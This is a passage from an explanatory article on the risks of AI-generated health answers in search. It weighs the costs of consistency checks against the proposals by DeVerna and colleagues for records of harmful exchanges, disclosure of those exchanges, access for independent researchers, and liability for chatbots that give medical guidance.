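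Such a check could also block many good answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 reverses its source, and the check catches 80% of these but also blocks 2% of correct answers. Out of 100,000 answers, it would block 80 reversed ones and 1,998 correct ones. That may be acceptable for first aid, where people can still use the ordinary results, but it would be harder to justify for questions about baby names.

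Withholding an answer when versions disagree has a similar drawback. The system would answer two or three wordings of the question and show only ordinary search results if the answers conflicted. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* reports a judge's score of 77.8 on trivia questions. If that score roughly equals the percentage of pairs that agreed, requiring two wordings to agree would withhold about 22% of answers. This rule would also miss errors that don't depend on wording. The liver test overview would have passed if, as reports suggest, it gave the same bad answer to several searches.

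### Giving outsiders a way to report harm

Checks inside a product can't show what happens after someone follows its advice. In *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (May 2026, not yet peer reviewed), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues argue that harm from such advice usually leaves no record outside the company. They describe a 60-year-old man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. Doctors treated him for bromide poisoning, with paranoia and hallucinations. They could not recover the conversation, so they never learned exactly what ChatGPT had told him.

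A doctor's advice normally leaves a note in the patient's file, and a harmful drug can lead to an adverse-event report, a record that regulators use to find patterns across many patients. DeVerna and colleagues propose similar arrangements for health advice from AI:

- People could obtain records of their own health conversations and show them to a doctor.
- Companies would disclose harmful exchanges, including those they found themselves, so that others could combine and investigate the reports.
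- Independent researchers would have continuing access to the systems that the public uses, in all languages.
- Health answers would draw only on sources that medical bodies had checked.
- Chatbots that give medical guidance would face liability similar to a doctor's for malpractice.

The paper does not measure how much harm these proposals would prevent. Using checked sources would not have stopped the seizure snippet, because the hospital's page was correct. Reporting also misses people who never connect a late diagnosis with a chatbot's reassurance, which is one reason to let researchers examine ordinary answers as well as complaints. But health conversations are private, so DeVerna and colleagues want rules on who can see what, and under what protections. They also note that the European Union already requires very large platforms to give researchers access to data, but companies have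 fallen well short of complying.

Google already lets users report bad snippets, but those reports go to the company whose product caused the problem. To help outsiders identify brittleness, a report would need to include the exact question, the full answer, the date, the model version and any pages the search returned. Investigators could then repeat the question and try other wordings.
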